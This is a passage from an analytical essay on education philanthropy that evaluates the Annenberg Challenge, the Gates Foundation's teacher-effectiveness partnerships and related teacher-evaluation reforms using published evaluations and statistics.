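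Chicago's schools now had two reforms with different aims. The Annenberg project invited teachers to rethink how they used time and to work with other schools, which might take years to affect test scores, while the city wanted higher scores soon. When the Consortium on Chicago School Research, based at the University of Chicago, surveyed principals in 1997, about a third reported conflicts between their network's priorities and the central office's policies. About 40 percent said the network had brought their school few or no useful resources. In about half the schools, teachers spent most of their school improvement time on other projects.

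The Annenberg project responded by asking for more attention to teaching and achievement. It turned away from the three original problems, stopped funding some weak networks and, in 2000, gave extra money to 18 schools it considered its most successful. By then the programme, which had started without a prescribed method, was moving towards the city's goal.

### What the evaluators found in Chicago

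The Consortium on Chicago School Research followed the project, which funded the research, from the 1996–97 school year to 2000–01. The Consortium says its researchers used pupils' test scores, repeated surveys, and interviews with teachers and principals. Nine-tenths of the funded schools were elementary schools, so the main analysis concentrated on them.

*Development of Chicago Annenberg Schools* (Wenzel, Smylie and colleagues, 2001) compared the funded elementary schools with other Chicago schools that had similar pupils, over the first three full years. In the funded schools, leadership became stronger, teachers worked together more, pupils reported closer relationships with adults, and test scores rose. But the comparison schools changed in much the same ways, and the funded schools did better in only a few areas. Pupils' engagement and classroom behaviour got worse in both groups.

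In 1999, 35 percent of pupils in the funded elementary schools scored at or above the national norm in reading, compared with 36 percent in elementary schools across the city. In mathematics the figures were 42 and 43 percent. The first group of funded schools had a slightly higher share of schools with low-achieving pupils than the city did, and that difference had almost vanished by 1999. Ten more networks joined in 1997, so the narrowing may at least partly reflect a change in which schools were funded.

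Scores rose about as much in the comparison schools, so something other than the grants probably raised scores across the city, possibly the new pressure to do well on that test.

Wenzel and colleagues called their results provisional and said that whole-school change takes years. But more time did not make the programme a success. Looking back on the project's research in 2004, Sconzert and colleagues wrote that the partners as a whole had not been "particularly successful" in improving the many schools they served.

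The funded schools had agreed to take part, so they may have had more willing principals than the comparison schools. That would make the grants look better than they were, so it cannot explain a missing effect. But the comparison schools could buy similar help. Since the 1988 law, an average elementary school had controlled about $500,000 a year in state anti-poverty money, and many schools spent part of it on programmes from outside reform groups. The results, like those for the teacher programme, therefore probably understate what outside help would achieve in a city where schools had none.

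### How thin was too thin?

Chicago's typical $39,000 grant was about 1 percent of a school's yearly budget. Rolling told The Chicago Reporter that the project first planned to fund about 100 schools but ended with 220 because of public pressure for results and the many early applicants. "It would have been much more manageable if we had stuck with 100 schools," he said. Others in the project came to agree that more money in fewer places might have brought more concrete results.

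At $39,000 each, 220 schools cost about $8.6 million a year. Divided among 100 schools, that money would have given each $86,000, a little over 2 percent of an elementary school's $3.8 million budget. To offer each school about a tenth of its budget, the project would have had to choose around 20. That would have been closer to the scale of the original proposal, but politically much harder in a city where two-thirds of schools had asked for money.

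The founders expected the partner to change how a school used the rest of its budget, its teachers and its day, since they did not expect $39,000 to change the school by itself. A partner received about $160,000 a year for a network that averaged six schools. That was enough to employ two professionals, or about a third of one person's working time per school. That person had to influence staff who often also had to attend to several other programmes and keep the school above the probation threshold.

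Yet spreading money thinly cannot be the whole explanation, because New York spread its grant at least as thinly. Its $25 million supported about 140 small schools over six and a half years, or roughly $27,000 per school a year, though those schools were smaller than Chicago's. *N.Y.C. Students at Annenberg Sites Were ‘Well Served,’ Report Finds* (Hendrie, 2002) describes a final evaluation in which the schools as a group performed strongly with pupils much like those in the city as a whole, although the evidence on achievement was mixed. Families often chose these schools, so part of the difference may come from who applied.

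In New York, the grant had gone to Deborah Meier and three other groups, all extending work they already knew how to do. Meier had spent more than twenty years creating small schools in East Harlem, and the foundation's advisers approached her without holding an open competition. In Chicago, many grantees received planning money to work out what they would do.

### Philadelphia's single plan

Philadelphia's superintendent, David Hornbeck, had a detailed plan for the whole district, called Children Achieving. It ran from 1995 to 2000, with $50 million from Annenberg and another $100 million in matching funds. It included academic standards and tests tied to them, rewards and penalties for schools' results, more decisions made by schools, and training for teachers and principals. Research for Action's *An Evaluation of Philadelphia’s Annenberg Challenge, Children Achieving* (2001) describes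 the group's five-year study with the Consortium for Policy Research in Education.

Hornbeck prescribed far more than Chicago's reformers did and had authority over the schools, but the results were still disappointing. The Philadelphia chapter in the study by Domanico and colleagues reports "modest gains". Jolley Bruce Christman and Tom Corcoran, who directed the official evaluation, titled their summary *The Limits and Contradictions of Systemic Reform*. The Thomas B. Fordham Foundation reviewed their work and thought it read like a case study of how hard it is to change a vast bureaucracy.

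Hornbeck wanted schools to make more of their own decisions, but he also wanted them to follow common standards and answer for their results on common tests. These aims are compatible if schools know how to reach the standards and have time to learn. Otherwise, principals have good reason to use their new freedom to choose whatever raises scores soonest. Even with all the matching funds, the programme had only about $30 million a year, which could add at most 3 percent to a district budget of more than $1 billion.

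Los Angeles took a third approach, grouping schools into "families" so that elementary, middle and high schools would coordinate. Herman and Baker (2003) concluded in *The Los Angeles Annenberg Metropolitan Project* that the project achieved some of its aims but not its ultimate goal of improving pupils' performance.

| | New York | Chicago | Philadelphia | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg grant | $25 million | $49.2 million | $50 million | $53 million |
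| Required match | Two for one | Two for one | Two for one | One for one |
| Who chose the method | Four groups already creating small schools | Each network and its partner | The superintendent | Local organisers, around school "families" |
| Reach | About 140 small schools | About 220 schools | Every school in the district | 14 districts |
| Result for pupils | Strong overall performance, mixed evidence on achievement | Gains much like those of similar schools | Modest gains | Main goal not reached |
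| Source | Hendrie | Wenzel and colleagues | Domanico and colleagues | Herman and Baker |

The four evaluations used different methods, so the table can't be used to rank the cities. But it shows that the sites varied widely in how much they prescribed, and that neither Chicago nor Philadelphia, the two extremes, achieved its goals.

### The programme's lessons and its critics

In its closing report, the Annenberg Challenge named teacher training as its largest and most productive activity and admitted that most big-city schools were still not doing their job. It said it had "learned the hard way" to expect setbacks, sudden policy changes and rapid turnover among leaders. In a statement published in The Chicago Reporter, the Chicago project also said that training had brought its greatest improvements. It added that outside partners could do little without a committed principal or group of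 teachers inside the school, and that too many partners in one school could do harm.

These lessons are plausible, and researchers did see better teacher training in Chicago's Annenberg schools. But pupils in those schools gained no more than other pupils in the years that Wenzel and colleagues studied. The claim that training was the best investment therefore rests on changes for teachers that had not yet been shown to benefit pupils.

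The harshest critics rejected the idea behind the programme. In the foreword to the Fordham study, Chester Finn wrote that the grants were based on the mistaken assumption that public schools mainly lacked expertise, which talented outsiders could supply. Raymond Domanico argued that the programme had worked through the same unions, school boards and politicians who had produced the existing schools. He said it had avoided the two reforms that would have shifted power: vouchers and charter schools, which strengthen parents, and outside standards with consequences, which strengthen the state. On this view, schools already knew enough to improve but lacked an incentive to do so. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Annenberg Challenge* similarly describes a donor with "little appetite for philosophical or political boat-rocking".

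The Challenge's defenders replied, as Education Week reported in 2000, that Fordham favoured vouchers and had looked at only three of 18 projects. Fordham's preference does not make its argument wrong, but the evidence from its three cities supports it less than it seems to. Chicago's founders distrusted the central office as much as Fordham did and kept it from controlling the money. Philadelphia had standards and consequences but made only modest gains, although Fordham could answer that the district was holding itself to account. Chicago's schools faced pressure from the mayor after 1995 and their scores rose, which supports Fordham, but pupils also became less engaged. New York's small schools did reasonably well inside the public system, where families had some choice among schools, so their results partly support each side.

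Fordham's criticism was better supported when it came to the goal. Annenberg had promised to change whole school systems, but by the programme's midterm report in 1999 its leaders were claiming only "small yet encouraging footprints". Helping individual schools was a smaller achievement, which charter schools and vouchers also promised.

### Can a funder prescribe too little?

"Top-down" describes the Annenberg Challenge poorly if it means that a donor imposed a method. Hendrie (2002), in *Annenberg Challenge Yields Lessons for Those Hoping to Change Schools*, noted that many people were involved in spending the money from the beginning. But local leaders could still make decisions for schools and teachers. The foundation gave Philadelphia freedom, and the superintendent used it to design a plan for every school. In Chicago, a teacher might have heard about the programme when a university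 or museum arrived with a project that the principal had agreed to join. To that teacher, it would have felt much like any other reform from above.

Critics of ambitious donors usually advise them to trust local people. Annenberg did, and Chicago's schools improved no faster than similar schools without his money. Local control did not get an entirely fair trial there, because the partners chose the projects and the mayor took over the system. But a funder who leaves the choice to a city will usually get the choice of whoever is best organised to apply, and no foundation can stop a legislature from changing the law. A plan that depends on local control has to work under those conditions.

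The foundation could have set stricter conditions without choosing a method. It could have required partners to have done long-term improvement work with schools, which would have excluded a third of Chicago's partners. It could have held the city to the ten sites in its own proposal and added more sites once some had shown results. It could also have refused to count old grants as matching money, which would have shown how much new support the plan had.

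The most serious omission was a common measure of results. Eighteen sites were trying different approaches at the same time, a rare chance to compare them. If every site had given some of the same tests and surveys, and followed similar schools without grants, the foundation could have found out whether New York's small schools did more for pupils than Chicago's networks or Philadelphia's standards. Instead, each site had its own evaluators and measures, so the evaluators could say little about how the approaches compared.

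Many of the reformers distrusted standardised tests, and some might have refused the money if the foundation had required a common one. Schools also tend to teach what a funder measures, as Chicago's probation policy encouraged them to do. The foundation could have reduced that risk by testing only a sample of pupils and attaching no rewards to the scores, since it needed the results to compare approaches, not to grade schools.

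## Carrying out a detailed plan: the teacher-effectiveness partnerships

The Annenberg Foundation let each city choose its own method. When the Gates Foundation shifted its focus from school size to teachers in 2009, it wrote down a sequence of steps and paid seven sites to follow them. Three were school districts: Hillsborough County in Florida, Pittsburgh in Pennsylvania, and Memphis in Tennessee, which merged with the surrounding Shelby County district during the programme. The other four were California charter school networks: Alliance, Aspire, Green Dot and Partnerships to Uplift Communities (PUC).

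### The chain and its price

The plan began with measurement. A site had to adopt a better way of rating teachers before it did anything else, as RAND's *Trends in Implementation* (2016) explains, and then manage its teachers by the ratings. Written out in full, the theory of change has five links:

1. Each site measures how well each teacher teaches.
2. The site uses the scores to decide whom to hire, keep and dismiss, what training to offer, and how much to pay.
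3. Teaching gets better, because weak teachers improve or leave and strong ones stay.
4. Low-income minority pupils get a fairer share of the good teaching.
5. Those pupils' achievement, graduation and college attendance rise sharply.

The foundation could get what it wanted from the money only if all five links in the chain held. A planner who thought each link was 80 percent likely to hold if the earlier ones held should have put the chance of all five holding at 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. At 70 percent per link, the chance is about 17 percent.

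The programme cost $597 million, according to the revised count by Stecher and colleagues, and the foundation paid $237 million of that. The other $360 million came mainly from the sites' general funds, federal grants and other local sources, so taxpayers paid more than the foundation did for its plan.

That total leaves out the hours that staff spent rating teachers. In *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, a post on Jay P. Greene's Blog, Greene notes that RAND valued that time at about $73 million for the 2014–15 school year alone. He multiplies this by seven years and concludes that the programme cost more than $1 billion in all. His estimate is probably too high, because rating should have taken fewer hours in the early years, while the sites were building their systems, and principals had already spent some time on evaluation before the programme.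 Even so, the figure for 2014–15 nearly equals the programme's average yearly spending on everything else.

### What the foundation knew about measuring teachers

Before the reforms of this period, American schools hardly measured teaching. Nearly every teacher received a satisfactory rating, according to Education Week (2021). A foundation wanted to use ratings for hiring and pay, so it paid for a large study to find out whether anyone could produce good ones.

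About 3,000 teachers in six districts, including Hillsborough and Memphis, volunteered for the Measures of Effective Teaching study. The researchers collected three kinds of evidence on each teacher: trained raters' scores for videos of lessons, pupils' answers to a survey about the class, and a **value-added score**, which estimates the teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. To calculate it, a statistician predicts each pupil's score from past results, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences over the teacher's pupils.

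Value-added scores have two well-known weaknesses. One is chance, because Wainer's equation applies to classes as well as schools. If pupils' scores scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average for a class of 25 has a standard error of 0.6/√25, or 0.12. If teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 40 percent of the variance in one year's value-added scores is due to chance. The other weakness is that principals do not assign pupils to teachers at random. A teacher who always gets the children with ambitious parents may look better than she is.

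To deal with the sorting problem, the study's researchers rated teachers in one year and in the next, 2010–11, randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same subject and grade in the same school. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Thomas Kane, Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reported that pupils assigned to higher-rated teachers learned more, by about as much as the ratings had predicted. But the teachers had volunteered, and many pupils did not stay with their assigned teacher. Random assignment within schools also cannot show whether the ratings fairly compare teachers in different schools, and the plan for fairer access required such comparisons.

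Greene has argued that the study undercut the foundation's plan because its measures were barely correlated. Teachers with high observation scores tended to have higher value-added scores, but the relationship was weak. One of the measures could be poor, both could be noisy, or they could reflect different parts of good teaching.

Noise alone can make two measures look much less related than they are. The correlation between them runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not due to chance. Suppose the value-added score has a reliability of 0.6, as in the example above, and an observation score from a visit or two has a reliability of 0.4. Even if the two measured exactly the same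 skill, the observed correlation would be only √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be about 0.25.

The random assignment is good evidence that the measures have some value, even though they agree only weakly. But the weak agreement matters a great deal to principals. With a correlation of 0.25, only about 36 percent of the teachers in the bottom quarter on one measure are also in the bottom quarter on the other, and about 37 percent are in the top half. A principal who uses such evidence to decide whom to train or dismiss will often choose the wrong teachers, and teachers will be aware of these mistakes.

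The study's final results appeared in January 2013, more than three years after the partnerships began. By then the sites had built their own rating systems, which relied on a kind of rating the study had not tested. Principals rated teachers they worked with every day and might have to dismiss, whereas the study's raters scored videos of lessons by teachers they did not know, and nobody's job depended on the scores.

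### How the sites scored their teachers

Every site combined classroom observations with growth in pupils' achievement to give each teacher an overall rating, called a **composite score**. Observers used a rubric, a written guide to what good teaching looks like at each level, and sites spent considerable time training and certifying them. RAND counts this as a success in itself, because each site gained a shared description of good teaching.

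Many teachers had no growth score of their own because no standardised test existed for their subject or grade. Some sites gave these teachers their school's average, so an art teacher's rating depended partly on how well her colleagues taught reading. Two art teachers at the same school got the same growth score, and their ratings could differ only through classroom observation.

Principals ran short of time to observe teachers. Some sites let other administrators do the visits, and some made visits shorter or less frequent, though fewer visits make a teacher's score noisier.

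By the end, most sites rated just 1 to 2 percent of teachers ineffective, and the share in the top categories had grown. This was partly because a teacher's observation score could offset a low growth score in the composite rating. Suppose a site scores observation and growth from 1 to 5, gives observation 60 percent of the weight, and rates anyone below 2 ineffective. A teacher with the lowest growth score, 1, and a middling observation score, 3, gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2, and passes. If observers rarely give scores below 3, few teachers will be rated ineffective.

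Weak agreement between the measures also pushes combined scores towards the middle, because few teachers do badly on both. If two measures on the same scale have a correlation of 0.25 and equal weight, a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean catches about 2.3 percent of teachers on either measure alone. The same cut-off catches only about 0.6 percent on the average.

Neither effect explains why ratings rose from year to year. Stecher and colleagues say that teaching may have improved, but they also found signs that observers were becoming more generous. The best evidence of this is a comparison that Greene quotes from the final report. In some sites, newly hired teachers' scores rose over time, as they would if hiring had improved, but the value-added scores that the evaluators calculated themselves did not. Experienced teachers' site ratings also rose, in much the same way as the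 new hires'.

Most teachers the evaluators surveyed thought the measures were valid, especially the observations, and most thought the system had helped them teach better. The system rated almost all teachers effective, which probably made it easier to like.

### Hiring and dismissal

The sites changed how they recruited, for example by working with local colleges or by making hiring easier for schools that struggled to fill posts. School leaders were fairly content with the process. But the evaluators found little evidence that the new teachers were any better, and schools with the greatest needs still had trouble attracting effective teachers.

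Effective teachers were no more likely to stay than before the programme. The evaluators found the same when they replaced the sites' ratings with their own value-added scores, so inflated ratings can't explain the result.

The programme made teachers with low ratings more likely to leave, some because their site dismissed them and others by choice. The three districts set criteria for denying tenure, starting an improvement plan or considering dismissal. The charter networks, which have no tenure, set no fixed criteria but took ratings into account. Sites generally chose to help weak teachers rather than dismiss them, and in 2015–16 they dismissed about 1 percent of teachers for poor performance.

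A rough calculation shows that replacing 1 percent of teachers can raise pupils' scores only slightly. On a bell-shaped distribution, the worst 1 percent of teachers are on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. If a site identified them perfectly and replaced them with average teachers, average teaching would improve by 0.027 of a standard deviation among teachers. If a teacher who is one standard deviation better raises pupils' scores by 0.15 of a standard deviation, pupils would gain 0.004 of a standard deviation, which no evaluation of seven sites could detect. Replacing the worst 5 percent would raise scores by about 0.015, still very small for a single year. Gains would build up if sites repeated this every year, but in practice replacements are often beginners, who tend to be below average, and ratings are sometimes wrong.

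To get a large effect from the scores, then, the sites had to improve the other 95 percent or more of their teachers, which training and pay were meant to do.

### Training that could not follow the scores

Each site planned to use a teacher's ratings to identify the training that teacher needed, and then to provide it. Every site offered plenty of training, including coaching, workshops, online materials and time for teachers to work together, but none found a good way to match it to individual scores. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the scores and feedback may not have been detailed enough. From a score of 2 for classroom discussion, a principal might learn that discussion is weak but not whether the teacher asks poor questions or moves on too fast. The sites also had few existing programmes to copy and lacked the people to develop new ones.

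Most school leaders said they used teachers' ratings to recommend training. The sites generally did not make the training mandatory, track attendance, or check whether teaching improved afterwards. Without that information, they could not identify and drop training that failed. Low-rated teachers were more likely than others to get individual coaching but generally no more likely to say the help had been useful.

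### Pay that most teachers did not find motivating

All seven sites paid some teachers more for good ratings, though amounts and rules varied. The evaluators asked teachers whether outstanding skill deserved extra pay and whether their own site's system motivated them to improve. The table gives the share who agreed strongly or somewhat, as Stecher and colleagues reported.

| Site | Outstanding skill deserves extra pay | Our pay system motivates me to improve |
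|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County | 90% | 32% |
| Pittsburgh | 73% | 51% |
| Shelby County (Memphis) | 91% | 30% |
| Alliance | 92% | 72% |
| Aspire | 96% | 65% |
| Green Dot | 78% | 24% |
| PUC | 80% | 32% |

The evaluators write that most teachers were not motivated at five of the seven sites, all but two of the charter networks. But their own figures put only four sites well below half, with Pittsburgh at 51 percent. Teachers at every site liked the idea of performance pay much better than the version they got. Design also seems to matter, since three times as many teachers at Alliance as at Green Dot found the system motivating, though both networks run charter schools in Los Angeles.

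The retention figures largely rule out the possibility that the money worked by persuading good teachers to stay rather than by making them try harder. No site created the career ladders the foundation had also wanted, in which a good teacher moves up through a series of roles with growing responsibility and pay. The districts set up a few posts for coaches and mentors, and the charter networks created more posts with a wider range of duties.

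### Whether teaching improved, and for whom

The evaluators found little evidence that teaching improved, whether they used the sites' composite scores or their own value-added estimates. According to the passages Greene quotes, mathematics teaching improved very slightly in Hillsborough and Shelby County. Reading teaching improved rather more in Shelby County but got significantly worse in Hillsborough and Pittsburgh.

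The plan also called for fairer access to effective teaching, but low-income minority pupils in the seven sites already had about the same access as other pupils when the programme began, at least as the evaluators measured it. A foundation could have checked this with existing records before making fairer access one of its main goals. A site could still have given these pupils better-than-average teachers to make up for disadvantages elsewhere, but that plan is more demanding and needs good teachers to move. By the end of the programme, these pupils' access had not improved, and in Hillsborough it had declined in both reading and mathematics.

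### What happened to pupils

The evaluators used difference-in-differences to compare each site with similar schools outside the programme, but analysed the four charter networks together. The table gives Stecher and colleagues' estimates for 2014–15, the last year they reported. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Site | Mathematics, grades 3–8 | Reading, grades 3–8 | English, high school |
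|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County | None | None | None |
| Pittsburgh | None | None | Positive |
| Shelby County (Memphis) | None | None | No estimate |
| Charter networks | Negative | None | Positive |

High school mathematics is missing because pupils did not all take the same tests. Of the 11 estimates, two are significantly positive, one is significantly negative and eight are not statistically significant. If the programme had no effect anywhere and the estimates were independent, three or more significant results would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Some of the three effects are therefore probably real, but no site improved in more than one column.

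Two caveats apply. In three of the four states, new state evaluation rules covered the comparison schools too. Reforms may also need more time to work. Stecher and colleagues planned to follow pupils' results for two more years, but no follow-up appears to have been published.

The interim findings had been more hopeful. RAND's evaluators reported in a 2016 press release, *Interim Findings on Teacher Reform Effort Show Small Positive Impact*, that pupils' results had begun to show a positive trend in 2013–14, after early years with few significant effects. Five of the six achievement estimates were rising, and RAND suggested that the reforms might be on the way to working after a difficult start. In *The Gates Foundation’s Teaching Partnerships*, Sawchuk (2016) reported much the same to teachers and administrators but noted that the programme had not yet produced widespread gains.

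Five of the six estimates rose, but if each were equally likely to go up or down, at least five would rise about 11 percent of the time. That calculation also assumes the estimates were independent, when one change in a state's test could move several at once, and all four states changed their tests during the programme. The next year's results again showed few significant effects, which supported the evaluators' caution in writing "might" in 2016.

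### Did the programme do harm?

Greene thinks RAND's summary was too favorable. After reading the report and its appendices, he concluded that the effects were "null to negative across a variety of outcomes". He accepts the statement that there was no widespread positive impact, but says it holds up only because the evaluators focused on 2014–15 and looked at each site separately. Across all years and sites, he counted more significant losses than gains, and he expects that a combined analysis would show a significant negative effect on test scores.

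RAND's wording is consistent with his reading. "No evidence of widespread positive impact" and results "not dramatically better" than at similar sites could both describe a programme that had done nothing or one that had done harm. The evaluators used the second phrase because they were reporting whether the foundation had met its goal of improving results dramatically. But as Greg Forster wrote in a comment under Greene's post, a reader comes away thinking there were gains, only smaller ones than the foundation had hoped for.

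Greene's description is too harsh for the final year, for which the table has two positive results and one negative. He has better support for the earlier years, including RAND's 2016 report, which described "a few transition years with little or negative impact". Both accounts can be right, because the final year is a better guide to what the reform would do once it had settled in, while the earlier years matter for the children who were in school as the adults learned to run it.

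Greene's forecast about a combined analysis is harder to judge. Counting significant losses and gains ignores how large each one is and how many pupils it covers. Hillsborough had about 200,000 pupils and Pittsburgh about 25,000, so an average that weighted pupils equally would depend mostly on Hillsborough, where the 2014–15 estimates were too small to distinguish from zero.

Greene's strongest evidence is the graduation figures. He reports that the appendix shows significantly lower graduation rates in Shelby County in every year but one, by as much as 15.7 percent, and in the charter networks in every year but one, by as much as 6.6 percent. Hillsborough's dropout rate rose by about 1.5 percent in one year. Only Pittsburgh improved, with dropout rates 1.3 to 3.5 percent lower.

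Pittsburgh's gain looks small next to Shelby County's loss, but as Greene points out, the dropout rate is an annual measure. Over four years of high school, a 3.5-point reduction in the annual rate could add up to more than ten percentage points for a class by graduation, about as large as the worst losses at other sites. Results differed a great deal between sites, and Pittsburgh may have done very well.

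It is also hard to believe that rating teachers cut graduation by 15.7 percent in a district where test scores in the last year were no worse than expected. A difference-in-differences estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in the funded district but not in the comparison schools. Memphis's schools merged with those of its suburbs in 2013, which could easily have affected graduation or how officials counted it, but the merger cannot explain the losses in earlier years.

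Greene also rejects the argument that the states' own reforms explain the poor results, and he is mostly right. If comparison schools adopted the same reforms, the estimated effect would shrink towards zero. It should not fall below zero unless the partnership sites carried out the reforms worse than other schools or gave up something useful to do so. On this evidence, the programme did not help pupils overall and probably harmed some of them in its first years, though the size of that harm is uncertain.

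### Rating teachers across whole states

The partnership sites were unusual and had a great deal of money, but a much larger test was going on at the same time. Under President Obama, federal grants and rules led most states to adopt new teacher evaluations. The older systems typically rated teachers satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The new ones had three to five ratings, combined several measures and often attached consequences to the results, as the Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* explains.

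States adopted the new systems in different years, and Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues used that timing to estimate the effect in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023). If one state began in 2012 and another in 2014, the second shows what would have happened in the first without the new system during those two years. Across 44 states and the District of Columbia, they found an average effect of almost exactly zero on achievement, high school graduation and college enrolment.

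The study was large enough for its null result to rule out gains as small as 0.015 of a standard deviation in achievement and 1 percentage point in graduation or college enrolment. An updated version of Bleiberg and colleagues' paper puts these limits at 0.017 and 1.2 points. A gain of 0.015 of a standard deviation would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.6th. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed economics journal in 2025.

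The researchers found little evidence that the effect varied with the rigor of a state's design, its specific features, or the kind of pupils and districts it covered. Supporters of the reforms could still argue that the average includes many half-hearted systems, because the researchers graded designs on paper. The partnerships show how a rigorous design can turn into a rating that nearly everyone passes.

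Results can differ between states even when the average effect is zero. The Hechinger Report, describing an earlier version of the study, wrote that pupils did better in about half a dozen states and worse in another half dozen. "There are some places where it did work well," Joshua Bleiberg, a co-author, told its reporter. Some of those places may have been lucky. Even if a reform did nothing anywhere, results across 44 states would still vary, with a few states at each end, just as small schools often appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking. An official who wants to copy the successful states first needs a reason to think that their success was more than chance.

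Bleiberg and colleagues name five things that may have held the reforms back: political opposition, the independence of local districts, a shortage of people able to do the work, the difficulty of transferring a good local programme to other places, and pay. Their point about pay is that teaching becomes less attractive when teachers can be fired for a bad score. Unless wages rise to compensate, some good people will go elsewhere and others will never apply.

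### Washington and Dallas

The best evidence that rating teachers can work comes from two cities, both of which changed teachers' pay substantially. Washington's school district introduced its system, IMPACT, in 2009, the year the partnerships began. Teachers rated ineffective faced immediate dismissal, and those rated minimally effective had a year to improve. Highly effective teachers could earn a bonus of up to $25,000 and, with a second such rating, a permanent raise. Private foundations helped pay for the system's first years.

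In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers whose scores fell just below the line for "effective" with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally good at teaching, but only those below the line were under threat of dismissal. This method, a regression discontinuity, is close to random assignment for teachers near the line. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half, and raised the scores of those who stayed by 0.27 standard deviations. Lenient scoring cannot easily explain the difference, since the same observers rated teachers on both sides of the line.

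The researchers could not tell from this comparison whether the whole district was better off. A later study by Melinda Adnot, Thomas Dee and colleagues (2017), *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, measured pupils' results directly. It found that when low-rated teachers left, mathematics scores in the affected grades rose by about 0.21 of a standard deviation. Washington evidently replaced those teachers with better ones, which the partnership sites mostly failed to do.

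Like most American districts, Dallas had paid teachers by experience and qualifications. In 2015 it replaced that salary scale with one based on teachers' ratings, which combined principals' observations, pupils' achievement and pupil surveys. It had made a similar change for principals two years earlier. The district also set in advance roughly what share of teachers would fall at each level, so lenient observers could not move everyone to the top.

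Eric Hanushek, Jin Luo and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Comprehensive Educator Evaluation and Pay Reform on Achievement*, compared Dallas with a weighted blend of other Texas districts whose scores had followed the same trend before the reform. In 2015 both were nearly 0.3 standard deviations below the state average in mathematics. By 2019 the blend's scores had hardly changed, while Dallas was only 0.08 below the average. The gain in reading was about half as large. The study covers only one district, which also changed its principals' pay and much else in the same years, so the researchers cannot say how much of the gain came from rating teachers.

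Both cities are also on the list because they succeeded, so a funder who studied only them would repeat the mistake of touring admired small schools. But the research on the two cities is much stronger evidence than a tour. It shows, as the partnerships could not, that a district can use its ratings to improve teaching if it acts on them and pays for what it asks of teachers. In both cities the superintendent could make those decisions. The Gates Foundation had to persuade seven sets of managers, and the unions in the three districts, to do the part of the plan that was hardest for them.

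Dallas also made more progress than any partnership site toward fairer access to effective teachers. It offered large salary supplements to highly rated teachers and principals who would move to its lowest-scoring schools. Andrew Morgan, Minh Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools*, found that scores in those schools rose almost immediately, to near the district's average. When the district later withdrew most of the extra pay, many of the teachers left and scores fell. A foundation starting such a scheme would need to know who would pay for it after the grant ended.

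## Deciding when to stop: the end of small-schools funding and the results that followed

The Gates Foundation stopped paying for new small schools a year before it began its teacher partnerships. When it decided to stop, researchers had not yet compared pupils who won a place at one of its schools by lottery with pupils who lost. The first such comparison appeared in June 2010 and favoured the small schools. Researchers have since followed pupils for six years beyond high school and published their latest results in January 2026.

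### Ending the evaluation early

The American Institutes for Research and SRI International had planned to study the foundation's high schools for eight years. In 2005 the foundation told them that it would end the study early, and it did so after five years. The original plan covered more than 70 schools, including ordinary high schools for comparison. *Foundation Shifts Tack on Studies* (Viadero, 2006), published in Education Week, reports Vander Ark's explanation that the schools in the study no longer represented the foundation's grants, which had changed as researchers uncovered problems. He wanted a database that would track measures such as graduation rates in every funded school and give answers sooner. Closer studies of some major grants and of the whole strategy would follow. He denied that the foundation was trying to "paint a rosier picture".

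Outside experts disagreed about the decision. Michael Kirst, a professor of education at Stanford, said that such changes take five to ten years to judge, and most schools in the study had been changing for only three or four. Paul Hill, who had advised the foundation on the evaluation, thought the researchers could have changed the sample. But Becky Smerdon, one of the study's leaders, thought it was a good time to step back. She said another report would only have recommended that the foundation focus on teaching and learning, and the foundation was already moving in that direction.

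The decision to stop mattered most for conversion schools, because three more years of data might have shown whether the evaluators had measured them too early. A database was a poor substitute, because a school's graduation rate does not show how its pupils would have done elsewhere. For start-up schools, the main doubt was that pupils had chosen to attend them, and researchers needed an admission lottery, not three more years of data, to resolve it.

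### Gates's reasons

Vander Ark left, and Vicki Phillips, who had run Portland's schools, took over the foundation's education work. Gates (2009) explained the new strategy in *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates*. The foundation had given over $2 billion to improve high schools, including changes to teaching and curriculum as well as school size. It had hoped that schools would need extra money for a few years and then run at their old cost per pupil with much better results.

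Gates wrote that many of the small schools "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way". Those schools had mostly avoided radical steps such as letting the principal choose the teachers. The foundation had also done better at creating schools than at changing existing ones. Many schools had higher attendance and graduation rates than their peers, but most of the schools fell short of the foundation's goal of having more pupils graduate ready for college.

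Gates admired a few exceptions, almost all of them charter schools with much longer days. He named High Tech High and KIPP, a charter network he had visited in Houston, and said the foundation would pay for more schools of this kind. It would also study why some teachers are much more effective than others, because achievement varies twice as much between classrooms in the same school as between schools.

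The evaluators' data supported what Gates wrote about new and existing schools. His case for charter schools was weaker, because he had visited schools that had already succeeded, as his staff had done in 1999 and 2000. The comparison of classrooms suggests that teachers matter a lot, but it is not evidence that a foundation can improve them. Gates also wrote that it is hard to test "with scientific certainty" what works in schools. That is true of most reforms, but New York had been filling places at its popular new schools partly by lottery since 2004, which allowed a more rigorous test. According to Greene, the foundation had already commissioned MDRC to study the results.

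### A lottery inside the admissions system

Between 2002 and 2008 New York closed 31 large high schools, where the average graduation rate was 40 percent, and opened more than 200 small ones. Of these, 123 were what MDRC calls **small schools of choice**, which admitted pupils without looking at their academic records and had 100 to 120 pupils in a grade. Bloom and Unterman (2014) studied these schools in *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*

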